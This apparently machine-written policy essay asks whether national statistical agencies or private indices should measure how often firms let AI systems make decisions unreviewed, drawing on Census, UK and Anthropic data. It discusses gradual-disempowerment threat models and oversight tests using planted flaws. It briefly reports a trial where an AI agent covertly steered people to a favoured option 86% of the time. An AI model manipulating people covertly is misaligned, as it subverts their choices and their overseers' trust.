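# Official Statistics on AI Delegation: Are They Worth Pursuing to Reduce Structural AI Risk?

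## What a statistic on AI delegation would count, and two ways to get one

AI delegation means letting an AI system's output take effect as a decision without a person deciding the case. A shop delegates when its AI software orders more stock and nobody checks the order. A hospital does not delegate when it shows a doctor an AI reading of a scan but leaves the diagnosis to her. National statistical agencies already count firms that use AI, but not firms that let it make decisions. Some people who worry about the long-run effects of AI want those firms counted too.

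Structural AI risk is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the distribution of influence, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, treat structure as a source of danger separate from accidents and misuse. GovAI's summary of the article gives the example of nuclear deterrence, which AI could destabilise even if no system malfunctions and nobody uses one with bad intent.

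### Why anyone wants the number

The demand for a delegation statistic stems from a structural worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that firms, governments and media respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and audiences. AI then outcompetes people in one role after another, and each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, restates the next step: as people become less central to running these systems, they become less able to keep the systems in line with human values. No AI has to seize power for this to happen. The loss would be global and permanent, and because people need a great deal of land, energy and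 other resources to live well, Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction.

Many people who take AI risk seriously doubt that last step. The same pressures might instead concentrate power in the few people who command the AI systems, which would be bad in a different way. Or the systems might work as extensions of their users, in which case delegating work to them would make the users stronger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The centralisation of power ranked among the top five for severity, but the loss of human agency and autonomy did not. The survey does not settle the question, because the experts were judging only the next five years and the loss of agency is by definition a slow process.

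The slowness of the process is also why people want a statistic. If no single step looks alarming, the only way to notice the change is to measure the same thing repeatedly. In section 6.2 of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Both are sensible, but a survey designer would first have to define "major", "primarily" and "unsupervised". Whether anybody would act differently on seeing such figures is a separate question.

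### Delegation is not adoption

AI adoption is any use of AI by a firm, worker or public body, whoever makes the decisions. Task automation is the narrower case in which an AI system does work that a person used to do. Delegation is also narrower than adoption, but it concerns who makes the decisions rather than who does the work. Disempowerment is a possible consequence of all three, though a firm can have a great deal of adoption, automation and even delegation without it.

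AI companies have delegated much more of their work than their decision-making to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, tracks how these companies hand their research and development to AI agents, separating work, review and decision-making. The handoff of work is nearly complete, with Anthropic's model, Claude, writing more than 90% of the code the company merges. Decision-making has been handed over least, and people still set the broad direction and make the consequential go/no-go calls, such as whether to release a model. A statistic on adoption or automated work would be near its ceiling at such a company, so it could barely rise as AI agents took over decisions.

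Even a figure that sounds like a measure of delegation may not be one. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. On the scale Anthropic uses, an AI system leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct course and approve the result. People therefore delegate smaller choices to the AI but, at least on paper, keep the final approval.

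Ordinary users make similar distinctions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey with 289 US responses, people separated how much of a task an AI should carry out, how much it should lead, and where humans should keep authority. Many were happy for it to do most of the work if they kept the final say. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, similarly distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. A delegation statistic needs to measure both, because an agent has taken over little if it has wide permission but refers everything to a manager, or if it works alone but only on one trivial choice.

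### Four firms

A programmer who lets AI write all her code but reviews every line before it goes live has adopted AI and automated heavily, but she has not delegated, because she decides what to accept. Most programmers seem to want this arrangement. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 developers, found that most accepted AI-produced work without ceding the decisions to the AI. For design and work with people, they wanted only decision support. But Pistillo and colleagues quote an admission in an Anthropic document that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A programmer who does that no longer fits this case, though she would still give the same answers on a form.

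The next example is a wholesaler whose AI reorders stock within a set weekly budget. Each order takes effect without a person deciding on it, so this is delegation, even though a person chose the budget and can change it tomorrow. Few people would worry about this case, but it exposes a problem with measuring the fraction of decisions made by AI. If the wholesaler places 100,000 automatic orders a year and its directors make twelve large decisions, AI makes about 99.99% of the firm's decisions, and the figure is useless. The word "major" in Kulveit and colleagues' metric has to exclude routine orders like these, and somebody would have to define it in a way that both a wholesaler and a hospital could apply. Counting money avoids some of this problem. If the budget is £50,000 a week, the firm has at most £2.6 million a year of spending that no person approves order by order, and its accounts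 department could probably find that number.

Suppose a lender's staff approve every AI recommendation without reading it, and a company's board follows AI advice it could reject. In both cases a person signs, so the forms and minutes record a human decision and the law treats it as one. It is much harder to establish whether a person actually made the decision.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its corporate examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants,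 because without his knowledge she might choose something worse.

Their model makes this exact. A principal (the board, say) and an agent (its adviser) look for a project. With probability E the principal learns what each project is worth, and with probability e the agent does. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth B to her. An uninformed principal accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, which is worth on average only a fraction α of B, where α measures how far their interests agree. Learning costs her effort, g(E). Her expected payoff is therefore

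E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term is the interesting one for a statistician because it covers the case, occurring with probability (1 − E)·e, in which the principal holds the formal authority but the agent makes the decision.

The lender's staff read nothing, so E is zero. If the AI always has a recommendation, e is one, and the AI has real authority over every loan, though it has no formal authority. This is delegation under the definition used here, since no person decides the case. But if a surveyor asks whether a person approves each loan, the lender can truthfully answer yes.

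The board is harder still, because its E could be anything and can't be inferred just from how often it overrules the advice. In the simple version of the model, α is the chance that both parties prefer the same project, and the board overrules a share E·(1 − α) of the proposals it gets. A board that studies everything (E = 1) and prefers the same project as its adviser 98% of the time overrules 2% of proposals. So does a board that studies only half of them (E = 0.5) and prefers the same project 96% of the time. Both boards' minutes would show the same overrule rate, even though the AI has no real authority on the first board and has real authority over half the decisions on the second.

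*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gives a reason to think that some of the conflict of interest in the model carries over to AI advisers, even though they have no careers to advance. Companies that buy an AI system inherit leanings that its vendor trained into it. When Park compared an open-weight model before and after that training, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context supplied a legitimate reason. Park also points out that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on the decisions. In 86% of cases in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. How much of that was due to the agent's influence depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

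Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human approvers override, which would measure E more directly. In the model, agreeing with a planted flaw is known to be wrong, so α is zero and the override rate equals E. The two boards with identical minutes would override 100% and 50% of the planted proposals. US airport security already tests screeners this way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray feeds. As Pistillo and colleagues concede, such tests probably overstate how well people normally review, because reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention. The tests are also far more intrusive than a questionnaire.

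Formal arrangements are much easier to measure. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) proposes asking firms whether front-line workers can act on AI recommendations themselves, whether the output goes to the worker or to a supervisor, and whether the firm has a procedure for when a person and the AI disagree. Any personnel department could answer these questions, but the lender could answer them too and appear well governed. So a statistic on delegation will either count formal authority, which is easy but misses the lender, or try to measure real authority, which needs a test or a good proxy.

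### The objection that none of this is disempowerment

Even if those problems were solved, the number might still miss what people fear. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may just be getting more done. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about skill, with the example of a navigator who has GPS but can no longer steer by the stars. They also hold that deference is a problem only when it leads people to hold false beliefs, make judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their values.

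The objection is plainly right about adoption figures, and it has force against delegation figures too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people lose their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. Dependence and temporary delegation do not qualify, and the wholesaler's stock system falls far short. Yet the same paper describes accumulated delegation as one possible route to permanent disempowerment, through decisions that are each reasonable but together weaken the institutions people use to challenge outcomes and revise objectives. On that view, delegation is something like exposure to a hazard, so a rising figure would be a reason to look closer but would not by itself be evidence of harm.

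Looking closer means checking whether the delegation can still be undone. Two wholesalers might delegate the same share of orders to AI. At one, a manager revises the budget every quarter, and two former buyers still on staff could take over at short notice. At the other, nobody has changed the settings in three years or remembers the suppliers' names. A statistic could distinguish them by recording who last changed the AI's objectives or limits and whether the firm could do the work without it. The forum post adds other evidence: whether people can predict what the system will do, what they say in interviews, and whether overseers catch planted errors. One reply warns that even if an overseer catches a planted error, the organisation may still do nothing because it fears liability or moves too slowly, and the test would miss this.

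A survey that asks whether AI has left people feeling less in control has a worse problem, because the people who have given up the most could easily answer no. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the exchange might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they rated those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Some of those users may have wanted to defer, but the problem for a survey is the same either way.

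### Counting the humans in the coalition

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, is the most formal attempt so far to measure who decides. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who can together settle the outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would leave the rest unable to do so. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

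In a credit committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such trios. If the committee is cut to three people and software does the rest of the work, the minimal coalition shrinks from three people to two. Moon and Boudreaux call this human disenfranchisement. If the committee instead keeps five seats but gives two of them to AI systems, there are still ten trios, but only one is entirely human. This is AI enfranchisement, which changes the composition metric. Moon and Boudreaux's remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the alternatives that reach the people who choose. If humans hold all five seats but an AI selects which applications they see, all ten trios are still entirely human and a count of seats does not change.

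In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the mechanisms and "practically invisible", because people never learn about the options that the AI left out. The lender example raises a related difficulty. A loan officer who signs without reading still occupies a human seat, so anyone calculating the human share of deciding coalitions must first decide whether to count her. The coalition framework gives a precise way to add up the answers to such questions, but not a way to find them.

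In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how far institutions are from it. A small group of people would fit that definition as well as a set of AI systems would, which may be a strength, since many sceptics of gradual disempowerment expect concentrated human power instead. Boudreaux names plainer indicators for everyday use: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. The first has the weakness already described, but time to decide is promising, because Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency are among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A loan officer with forty seconds per file, for example, doesn't have time to read the files. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which would assess what each new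 model might do to human decision-making. These audits would examine models and the settings where people deploy them, but somebody would still have to find out how common each setting is.

### Official or private

A government could produce the statistic. An official statistic is a figure that a government statistical agency produces, or that others produce under its rules, with published methods and legal confidentiality for respondents. The definition does not require accuracy. A private index is a repeated measure from a university, company, charity or research group outside that system. If Sharma and colleagues repeated their analysis of conversations every quarter and published the results, that would be a private index.

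Some existing proposals fall between the two. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a reporting standard for frontier AI companies. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of coalitions as a dimension of AI risk. Both are government bodies but not statistical agencies, so their figures would have government backing without being official statistics in the sense used here.

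People who want a figure covering the whole economy have two main strategies. One is to lobby the statistical agencies first, for example by persuading the US Census Bureau to add questions about delegation to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which surveys employer businesses every two weeks and already asks about AI use. The questions might go in as a supplement, a temporary block attached to an existing survey. The other strategy is to build academic or private indices first, learn which questions work, and approach the agencies later or not at all.

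The choice between them depends on four claimed differences, and lobbying does better on three. The first is coverage. An agency can sample from a register of businesses, so it can reach the wholesaler, who would never appear in an AI company's published research. Private researchers can see more detail, but only for some users. Sharma and colleagues had 1.5 million conversations, all from one company's consumer product. The second is independence. Two of the paper's four authors wrote it while at Anthropic, which makes the product, and Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies choose what to disclose and when, and that each uses its own metrics. An agency has no AI model to sell, although it does answer to a government. The third is legitimacy, where the claim is that legislators and hostile lobbyists will accept an official figure but would pick apart a charity's.

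The argument for using a research group is speed. It can write its questions one month and field them the next, while an agency has to test the wording, get it cleared and find room for the questions on its form. How much this matters depends on where one expects decisions to be handed to AI first. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier AI companies expect to hand their own research and development over to AI completely between 2027 and 2028. Wholesalers, lenders and boards will presumably take longer, though nobody has the data over time to show it.

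## Coverage: what each route can see

Coverage depends on which units can be counted, such as firms, public bodies and households, and on which aspects of delegation the questions cover. An official figure can have better coverage of firms because an agency can sample from a register of businesses, but this doesn't ensure better coverage of delegation. A survey of every firm in a country that asked only whether they used AI would include all the firms but provide almost no information about delegation. An AI company's records of when its customers approve or interrupt an agent contain more detail about delegation but cover only that company's customers.

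### Who gets the Census Bureau's form

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the BTOS samples about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides them into six panels. The bureau contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business hears from it every twelve weeks for a year. The business then stays out of the sample for at least another year. Answering is voluntary. For a supplement, the bureau pools all six panels, so collecting the latest AI supplement took from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026.

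About 10% of businesses, or around 117,000, responded to the supplement, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). That is far more businesses than a private survey is likely to reach. The bureau weights the replies to correct for differences in response between states, sectors and sizes of business, but it cannot correct for differences between firms that are alike in all three. If firms that delegate answered half as often as similar firms that do not, the published share would be roughly half the true one. Nobody knows whether the bias runs in that direction, and firms that are keen on AI might be more willing to answer questions about it.

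The bureau leaves out farms, railways, the postal service, the central bank, private households and all of public administration. It also surveys only businesses with employees. Most businesses without employees are presumably people working for themselves, and leaving them out does little harm. But the rule would also exclude a company in which AI systems did everything and nobody was on the payroll, which is about the most complete delegation one can imagine. There may be hardly any such companies today, but a statistic meant to detect a slow change should still be able to count them.

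The sample that the bureau used until July 2026 also missed new firms. It came from the 2023 business register, so a firm founded in 2024 could not be selected. This matters because younger firms use AI more, according to a survey of executives in four countries (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). The register is weakest for young companies with few staff, where one might expect delegation to appear early.

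A large company fills in one form for all its domestic operations, so a bank with thousands of branches gives a single yes or no. If a company operates in more than one sector, the bureau counts it in the national total but leaves it out of the sector figures. A published rate for finance would therefore omit some of the firms that people most want to know about.

### Thirteen questions about AI

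The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), in the questionnaire for its 2025–26 supplement, defines AI as systems that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and gives decision-making as the first example. None of the thirteen questions about AI that follow is about who makes the decisions.

The bureau first asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks, and then which of fifteen functions, from production and purchasing to human resources and legal compliance, used it in the past six months. Respondents whose business used AI then say whether it performed a task previously done by an employee, supplemented an employee's task, or introduced a new task. If it performed tasks previously done by an employee, they also say whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large. The next questions cover whether AI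 replaced existing software or equipment, whether total employment rose or fell, and what the business changed in order to use AI, such as training staff or buying cloud storage. Three more cover employees' own use of AI, including generative tools like ChatGPT. The last three cover plans for the next six months and reasons for having none.

The questions on tasks that employees used to do are the closest proxies for delegation, but they don't track it closely. The programmer described earlier lets AI write all her code and reviews every line. Her employer should tick the box for a task previously done by an employee, although she delegates nothing. The lender whose staff approve every AI recommendation unread would probably tick the box for supplementing an employee's task, because employees still approve the loans. An analyst who used task replacement as a proxy for delegation would therefore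 wrongly count the programmer's firm and wrongly leave out the lender.

Wholesalers with identical AI ordering systems could give different answers, depending on their history. If a human buyer used to place the orders, the firm ticks the box for a replaced task. If the AI took over from an older reordering program, the change belongs under the question about existing software. A wholesaler that has used AI since it opened might call the ordering a new task, or tick nothing.

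Task counts are also hard to interpret because the form doesn't define "small" or "large" and has no way to mark which tasks matter. A lender that let AI make all its credit decisions could truthfully report a small number, because deciding who gets credit is one task. A marketing agency that lets AI resize pictures, write captions and sort files could report a large number.

### What the supplement found

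In the accompanying working paper, also called *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Adoption reached 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%) and strategy and business development (45%). Asking a chatbot for ideas about next year's prices would count as strategy, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. Bonney and colleagues list distribution, production and sourcing as the functions least likely to use AI, so the wholesaler with its automatic orders is still unusual.

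Two thirds of AI-using firms (66%) said they used it solely to supplement employees' tasks. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. So at most 34% of AI users replaced any tasks, and at most 29% of those replaced more than a few, which comes to about 10% of AI users and just under 2% of all firms. Only 2% reported that AI had reduced employment. On this evidence, large-scale replacement of employees' tasks was rare in American business in the winter of 2025–26. This upper limit doesn't carry over to delegation, because a firm can use AI solely as a supplement and still let it make decisions, as the lender does.

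Weighting by employment makes sense for measuring adoption, because most American firms are tiny and employ only a minority of workers. For measuring delegation, it could push the figure in the wrong direction. Suppose an industry consists of two lenders with 1,000 staff each, and one hands its loan decisions to AI. The employment-weighted share of firms that delegate is then 50%. If that lender lays off 800 people it no longer needs, it has 200 of the remaining 1,200 workers, and the share falls to 17%, although AI is making as many decisions as before. Weighting by sales would avoid this, and the bureau already uses firms' receipts to determine which ones are eligible for the survey.

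### Four words and a doubling

Until autumn 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". This question was not meant to cover simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). From 17 November 2025 the bureau asked about use in any business function.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, gives figures that can be used to estimate the effect of the new question. Under the old wording, adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, over the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of just under 10%. By the end of December it was about 18%. Some of the increase may be real, because a government shutdown left a six-week gap in the data around the time the question changed. But at the previous year's pace, six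 weeks would have added about half a percentage point. Nearly all of the rest must come from the new question.

The effect also varied between industries. Reported use rose 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, probably because a consultancy's documents are its product, so AI that drafts them already counted, whereas a manufacturer whose marketing department used AI could truthfully say that it played no part in producing goods. No single correction factor would therefore fix the old series. After the break, reported use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

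In a July 2025 copy of the form for the Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal surveys, the U.S. Census Bureau mistakenly kept the narrow wording for current use but used the broad wording for expected use. Had it sent that version to businesses, they would have appeared to be planning a large increase in adoption, mostly because the two questions were worded differently. A delegation question would be at least as sensitive to wording, because "without approval", "without review" and "automatically" could each cover a different set of firms.

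### Why the adoption figures disagree

The main alternative to surveying a sample of all firms is to survey senior executives. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI and that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Central banks helped run the survey because executives are more likely to answer them, so it was less of a private effort than most academic projects.

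Surveys of executives reach the people who ought to know who decides what in a company. An executive can say whether the company's credit policy lets software reject an applicant, while the person who handles the Census Bureau's emails may not know. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about AI use and its past and expected effects, but none of their four main findings is about who has the final say.

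Allen compares the Census Bureau's survey with two others. One is the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which is the American part of this work. The other is the Real-Time Population Survey, in which academics ask individuals about generative AI. The table adds the employment-weighted result from the Census supplement, which came out after Allen's note.

| Measure | Who answers | Share using AI |
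|---|---|---|
| BTOS, every firm counts equally | Whoever completes the form | 18% |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Whoever completes the form | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, generative AI at work | Individual workers | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, language models only, weighted by employment | Executives | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, any AI, every firm counts equally | Executives | 69% |
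| Survey of Business Uncertainty, any AI, weighted by employment | Executives | 78% |

These figures all date from the same few months. Allen thinks the biggest reason they differ is probably the mix of firms and the unit each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. They are about 2% of the BTOS respondents and 27% of the executives' sample, and they use AI more than small firms do.

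The later Census figure suggests that firm size explains less than Allen supposed. Weighting by employment raises the BTOS result from 18% to 32%, but the executives' figure on the same basis is 78%, so 46 points of the original 60-point gap remain. Wording probably explains a good part of that. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, which gave them more chances to say yes. But the executives' figure for language models alone is still 22 points above the BTOS figure for AI of every kind. Allen suggests that business leaders may also feel pressure to report using AI, and that BTOS respondents may still think the question is about substantial use.

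Many people who answer business surveys may not know whether their colleagues use AI. In the Census supplement, firms where workers use AI in their tasks account for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a household survey, 41% of workers use generative AI in their jobs. Anyone who uses AI at work is at a workplace where somebody uses it, so the two figures could match only if every worker at those firms used it, which is very unlikely. The household survey presumably includes public employees and the self-employed, which makes the comparison less exact, but the simplest explanation is that many people who filled in the Census Bureau's form did not know their colleagues were using AI. Another 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI.

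This is a bigger problem for a delegation statistic than for an adoption statistic. Invoices and login screens show that software is in use, but there is much less evidence of whether anybody reads a recommendation before approving it, so the person completing the form would usually have to guess.

### A British question about checking

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), seems to include the closest existing question to one about delegation. Between February and May 2025, the department's contractors telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees and interviewed whoever was responsible for technology. They asked the 700 businesses that used AI how much human oversight they applied to its outputs or decisions. Of these, 67% reported significant input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none.

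It is encouraging that a government has asked businesses such a question and that only 3% were unable to answer. But the question has problems as a measure of delegation. The lender would report significant checking, since its staff approve every loan. The few firms that checked nothing were mostly not handing over anything important. In follow-up interviews, businesses without oversight tended to be light or recent users. One small construction firm used its chatbots in a very basic way once a month, and a large manufacturing or agricultural business used ChatGPT for time-saving tasks that it thought needed no oversight. The firms that checked nothing were also only 2% of 700, or about fourteen firms, which is too few to follow a trend.

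The interviews were more revealing than the percentages. Most businesses told DSIT that a person always reviewed the output, but only a few had a procedure for this, and the check was usually left to whoever had used the tool. Among businesses that used AI, 7% used AI agents, the systems most likely to act without approval. Hardly anyone interviewed could define the term, so a survey question that relied on the phrase "agentic AI" would have measured familiarity with the term as much as use of the systems. The fieldwork is more than eighteen months old, and both the systems and public familiarity with them have changed a great deal since.

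The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is the survey's second wave, covering 3,503 businesses interviewed between January and April 2026. It again has a section on human input or oversight, and adds sections on companies' AI policies and on intensive adopters. Britain therefore has the beginnings of a repeated measure of checking, without anyone having lobbied a statistical agency to add one. The department lists the survey as research and analysis, so it too falls between an official statistic and a private index. Data can thus be collected a third way, by a ministry with the budget to hire a polling contractor.

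Britain's Office for National Statistics has a longer data series but asks less about how deeply businesses use AI. It regularly surveys AI use among businesses with ten or more employees, and measures depth by counting the AI technologies each business uses. According to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026), use rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in June 2026, with an average of 1.6 technologies per adopter. This count doesn't show how much a business delegates, because a lender could hand over every loan decision to a single technology.

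### What usage logs record

AI companies can see how customers use their models from the records on their own servers, without having to ask. The best-known measure built on such records is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic last updated in June 2026. It sorts uses of Claude into augmentation, in which the person learns, gets feedback or works through several drafts with the model, and automation, in which the person hands the task over. Anthropic describes automation as delegating to Claude, but only the work is necessarily delegated. Someone who asks for a finished email in one go has automated the writing, but she may still read it, change it or decide not to send it.

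On Claude.ai, where people type to the model, the split between augmentation and automation has hardly changed. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that augmentation made up 53% of conversations in February 2026, against 52% in November 2025. Automation was more common where a company's own software calls the model and nobody needs to type. Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automated in its September 2025 report. PPC Land reports that the automated share then fell sharply between November and February, and attributes this to a change in how the index classifies workflows. If so, log-based indices have series breaks too, and outsiders are less likely to spot them than breaks in a survey with a public questionnaire.

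In January 2026 the index came a little closer to measuring authority. Anthropic (2026) introduced measures that it produces by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, including how much autonomy the user gave the model. For the June report, Anthropic (2026) looked at what people take away from their sessions, such as explanations, and added early findings from a user survey launched in April. The survey suggests that Anthropic sees transcripts as insufficient. A transcript ends when the model delivers its answer, and the decision often comes afterwards, in a meeting or in another program.

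Records from AI agents are more informative, because an agent acts as well as answers. A coding agent may ask permission before it deletes a file, for example, and its log can show what the user told it to do, whether they approved each step or gave standing permission, and when they interrupted. Logs are also timestamped, so they can supply one of the indicators Boudreaux suggested, how long people take to decide, without anyone having to plant errors. Someone who approves a forty-page contract in four seconds has not read it, but an hour's delay doesn't show that someone did, because they may have been doing something else.

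*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much records of this kind can reveal inside one company. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. This puts a rough limit on oversight, since an employee who spends four hours of a forty-hour week reading can get through at most a fifth of the output. In Aghion and Tirole's model, E is the probability that the person in charge knows what the proposals are worth. For this employee, E could not be much above 0.2 unless she could check work without reading it. Employees appear to have noticed the problem, since they are building tools to make agents' work visible and to monitor it.

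Anthropic is a very unusual employer, however, and its index has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It doesn't cover firms' use of another company's models or of open-weight models run on their own machines. It also misses older kinds of AI, such as a credit-scoring model trained on a bank's own data, because they don't run on Anthropic's servers. When a software company builds Claude into a product, all its clients' use arrives through one account, so a thousand wholesalers may look like a single customer. Logs can show that AI approved 5,000 invoices, but not how many invoices people approved without it, so logs alone can't show what fraction of decisions AI made.

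Logs cover some people whom business surveys exclude, especially households. For example, someone who lets an AI agent choose her insurance is delegating a decision, but the Census Bureau's business surveys don't cover it.

### Indices of power

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a broader measure of influence, a composite of how much power different groups have over AI and, through it, over others. The index is still a design. The paper sets out the dimensions of power to combine and recommends that a panel of experts settle the indicators over several rounds of anonymous feedback. The index would measure the power of the groups that shape AI, such as technology companies, rather than the power of algorithms. If a bank's AI came to decide every loan, the index would presumably credit the power to the bank or to the AI's developer. That would be useful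 to people who expect AI to concentrate human power, but it could miss the case in which nobody at the bank is really in charge.

The website *Tracking AI Influence* focuses on gradual disempowerment. It gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and social systems, along with recent news. A dashboard like this is cheap and can bring scattered figures to people's attention, but it doesn't improve coverage because it can show only what its source surveys and logs measure.

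### Purchased software and government

Combining the official and private sources would still leave large gaps, including AI inside software that firms buy for some other purpose. A landlord might use a tenant-screening service that rejects applicants automatically, think of it as a website, and tell the Census Bureau in good faith that his business doesn't use AI. DSIT found some signs that this confusion might be common. Most businesses that used AI had bought it ready-made, many were unclear about what technology was behind their tools, and 27% had spent nothing on AI in 2024, which DSIT thinks could partly reflect AI built into products they already had.

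Vendors know much more about these decisions than their customers do. The screening company can count how many applications its system rejected without a person looking at them, and a survey of software sellers could collect that number. The BTOS form covers a business's own use of AI, so the screening company would report on AI use in its own offices and leave out the decisions its system makes for landlords.

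Government is the other gap, a strange one for a statistic about human influence over the economy and the state. Allen notes that state and local government is among the five largest American sectors by both output and employment. The Census Bureau excludes public administration from BTOS, DSIT's survey left out public administration, education and health, and executive surveys cover businesses. If a tax office let an AI system choose whom to audit, none of these surveys would detect it, however well the questions were worded, because they don't cover tax offices. An AI company's logs may well include civil servants, but mixed in with other users, and would miss a tax office that ran a model on its own computers.

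## Independence and legitimacy: who controls the number and who believes it

Whoever controls a delegation statistic decides what to ask respondents, how to turn their answers into a number, and when to publish it. A statistic is independent if statisticians make those decisions and nobody with a stake in the answer can overrule them. It is legitimate if people accept it as accurate even when it hurts their interests. Suppose a survey found that 40% of lenders let AI decide on loans. The figure would be legitimate if the banks' lobbyists argued about what to do next rather than about whether it was true. If the survey found 2%, the same test would apply to people who fear gradual disempowerment.

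Much of Greece rejected a deficit figure that had been produced independently. In 2010 Andreas Georgiou took over the Greek statistical office and put the previous year's budget deficit at more than 15% of GDP. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted his numbers. Greek politicians accused him of inflating the deficit to justify austerity, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for publishing it without a vote of his board.

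LIBOR, the London interbank rate, was widely trusted even though the banks behind it were not independent. For decades, a trade association of banks asked large banks every day what it would cost them to borrow from one another, dropped the highest and lowest answers, and averaged the rest. Lenders and borrowers had opposite interests in the rate, but both accepted it in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. The banks chose the question, supplied the answers and made money from the result, and in 2012 regulators began fining them for skewing their answers. AI companies' own figures could also be trusted for a long time without being reliable.

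### Protections on paper

The UN Statistical Commission adopted ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014, but nobody enforces them. The second principle is that agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds. Agencies should also explain their methods, keep individual answers confidential and speak up when somebody misuses their figures.

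American protections have more legal force, but the statistical agencies they cover have political superiors. The United States has no central statistical office. The Census Bureau belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) belongs to the Department of Labor. Title 13 of the US Code makes it a crime for Census staff to reveal a respondent's answers. A 2018 law requires statistical agencies to be objective and their parent departments to support them in that, and a 2024 regulation defines these duties in detail. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also tells agencies, in the first of its statistical directives, to keep political influence out of how they produce and publish statistics.

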